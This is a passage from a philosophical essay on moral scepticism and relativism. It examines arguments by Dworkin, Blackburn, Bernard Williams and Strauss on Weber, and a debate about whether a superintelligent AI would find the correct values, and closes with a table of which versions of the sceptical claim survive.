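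Many sceptics would deny that they are answering the question. Someone who says that the number seven is not heavier than the number five is not claiming that they weigh the same. Streumer makes a similar point about lying. His error theory entails that lying is neither wrong nor permissible, because nothing has either property.

*Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis* (2016) states the opposite view, that denying that abortion is wrong is simply affirming that it is permissible. This is correct if "permissible" means only "not wrong", but in that sense a stone is also permissible. Everyone who calls an act permissible means more than that.

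Dworkin could answer that people have to act, and that a woman who accepts that there is no moral objection to an abortion will behave as if it were permissible, whatever she thinks about moral properties. But she might refuse to have one because she hates the idea, without asking whether anything permits her to act on that feeling. Similarly, Ruth turned down the job because she loves the cello, without first concluding that she was allowed to love it.

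Blackburn raised a different objection. If "slavery is objectively wrong" is only a more emphatic way to say that slavery is wrong, Dworkin's opponents can say it too. In a reply published by the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, Blackburn wrote that Dworkin's title might as well have been "Slavery is wrong: you'd better believe it". Richard Rorty, one of the philosophers Dworkin was attacking, would not have objected to that claim, since he never doubted that slavery was wrong.

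Dworkin's argument is most convincing against people who move from "no independent standard ranks these ends" to "these ends are equally good". The second claim is a ranking, and only a value could support it. He also left room for a modest scepticism, noting that a man who calls football a worthless game may admit that this is only his taste. Ruth could take the same view of how people spend their free evenings, perhaps because she thinks they may live by whatever they love if they harm nobody. That would be internal scepticism, since she would be relying on a value.

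### What people conclude from it

People who accept the claim that no objective criterion exists often conclude that anything goes, that everyone should be tolerant, or that they ought to give up their own values. These conclusions are about what to do, but the claim is only about which standards exist, so each conclusion needs a value as a further premise.

Someone who concludes that everything is permitted assumes that people may do whatever no objective standard forbids. If he thinks this assumption is objectively correct, he accepts an objective standard. If it is only a rule he happens to like, people who dislike it can ignore it.

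In *Morality* (1972), the English philosopher Bernard Williams criticized an argument for tolerance that he called vulgar relativism. According to this argument, "right" can only mean "right for a given society", so it is wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with another. Williams pointed out that the conclusion is supposed to apply to every society, and so uses "wrong" in a sense that the premise does not allow. If the premise were true, whether a society did wrong by interfering would depend on its own standards, and a nation of conquerors might admire interference.

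Williams also denied that people should try to suppress their reactions to other societies. Cortés and his men were horrified when they encountered human sacrifice in Mexico. Williams thought it absurd to dismiss their horror as narrow-mindedness, because it showed that they saw the people there as human beings.

In a later essay, *The Truth in Relativism*, he defended a more limited relativism about ways of life that nobody could now adopt, such as a medieval samurai's. He thought there was little point in our asking whether such a life is better or worse than ours. This version avoids the inconsistency because it does not tell anyone to be tolerant. But it does not apply to Ruth and Daniel, since either could take up the other's way of life next month.

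Dworkin suspected that many relativists start from the moral conviction that judging other cultures by universal standards is imperialistic and disrespectful. If so, they already had a reason to be tolerant before they became relativists.

### Strauss on Weber

The political philosopher Leo Strauss thought that some liberals had made a similar mistake. In *Natural Right and History* (1953), he described people who believe that nobody can know what is good and infer that everyone must tolerate every opinion about it. But he argued that if tolerance is only one value among many, intolerance is as defensible as tolerance.

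Strauss then turned to Weber, who thought that no science could settle conflicts between ultimate values, yet admired people who devote themselves to a cause and despised those who drift through life. Strauss argued that, on Weber's own view, devotion could be no better than drifting, and a noble cause no better than a base one. Weber also accepted that nobody can prove the value of scientific truth, so he could not show that a scientist is right to prefer it to comforting illusions. Strauss concluded that Weber's view leads to nihilism, in which a rational person must regard every preference as equally legitimate, however evil or insane.

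Strauss was right that Weber could not derive his admiration for devotion from his theory, but Weber could still hold it as one of his own values. Strauss concluded that Weber's premise makes all preferences equally legitimate, which does not follow. If reasoning cannot rank preferences, it cannot show that they are equally legitimate either. Even if Weber's view did lead to nihilism, that would not show it to be false. Strauss himself warned that Hitler's having shared a view does not refute it.

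### Whether it matters which values a person has

The suggestion that people should give up their values came up in an online discussion about whether a superintelligent AI would discover the correct values. A realist argued that if no value system is objectively better than another, it cannot matter which one anybody uses. An anti-realist answered that of course it matters, because it does by her own values, and by those values her system is better than Hitler's.

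The realist's argument has the same form as the inference to nihilism that Kahane reconstructed. Its first premise is that no value system is objectively better than any other. Its second is that it matters which value system people use only if one is objectively better than another.

Both participants rejected the conclusion. The realist accepted the second premise and rejected the first. He thought suffering is bad whatever anyone's values are, and that a universe containing one person in endless agony would be worse than nothing. The anti-realist accepted the first premise and rejected the second.

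The realist also called the anti-realist's position self-defeating, because if it were true, it could not objectively matter whether it was true. That consequence does follow, but it doesn't undermine the position. It may not objectively matter how many hairs Daniel has on his head, but there is still a right answer, and anyone can coherently assert it.

The anti-realist had the stronger argument on this point. The first premise alone gives Ruth no reason to stop caring about the cello. She would have one only if she also wanted to care about nothing that lacks objective support, and she may not want that. But Hitler could also have said that his values were better by his own standards. The anti-realist showed that a person can keep her values without an objective criterion, but not that people with other values would have to accept her reasons for preferring them.

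### Which versions of the claim survive

| Charge | Version it defeats | Version that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts itself | "Nothing is objectively true" or "Every opinion is arbitrary" | "No independent standard ranks ultimate ends" |
| It fails its own test | "Every standard is arbitrary unless events can count against it" | A demand for independent support that people can defend with arguments and examples, and that ends might also meet in that way |
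| It removes the reasons for believing it | The denial of all reasons, if someone offers it as a view we have reason to believe | The denial of reasons that favour one ultimate end over another, if its defenders can explain why reasons for belief are different |
| It is a position within ethics | "All ends are equally good" or "Everything is permissible", if someone presents it as neutral | The denial that an independent ranking exists, with no verdict on which ends are good |
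| It has no practical consequences by itself | "So anything goes", "so be tolerant" and "so give up your values" | The claim without any advice, or with advice that openly relies on a value |

The third ruling is the least secure, because the limited denial would fail too if the only plausible account of reasons for belief also allowed reasons for ultimate ends. Dworkin would dispute the fourth, since he thought that nobody can reject every ranking without giving a verdict. He showed that many apparently neutral sceptics do give a verdict, but the comparison with the weight of numbers suggests that they could avoid giving one.
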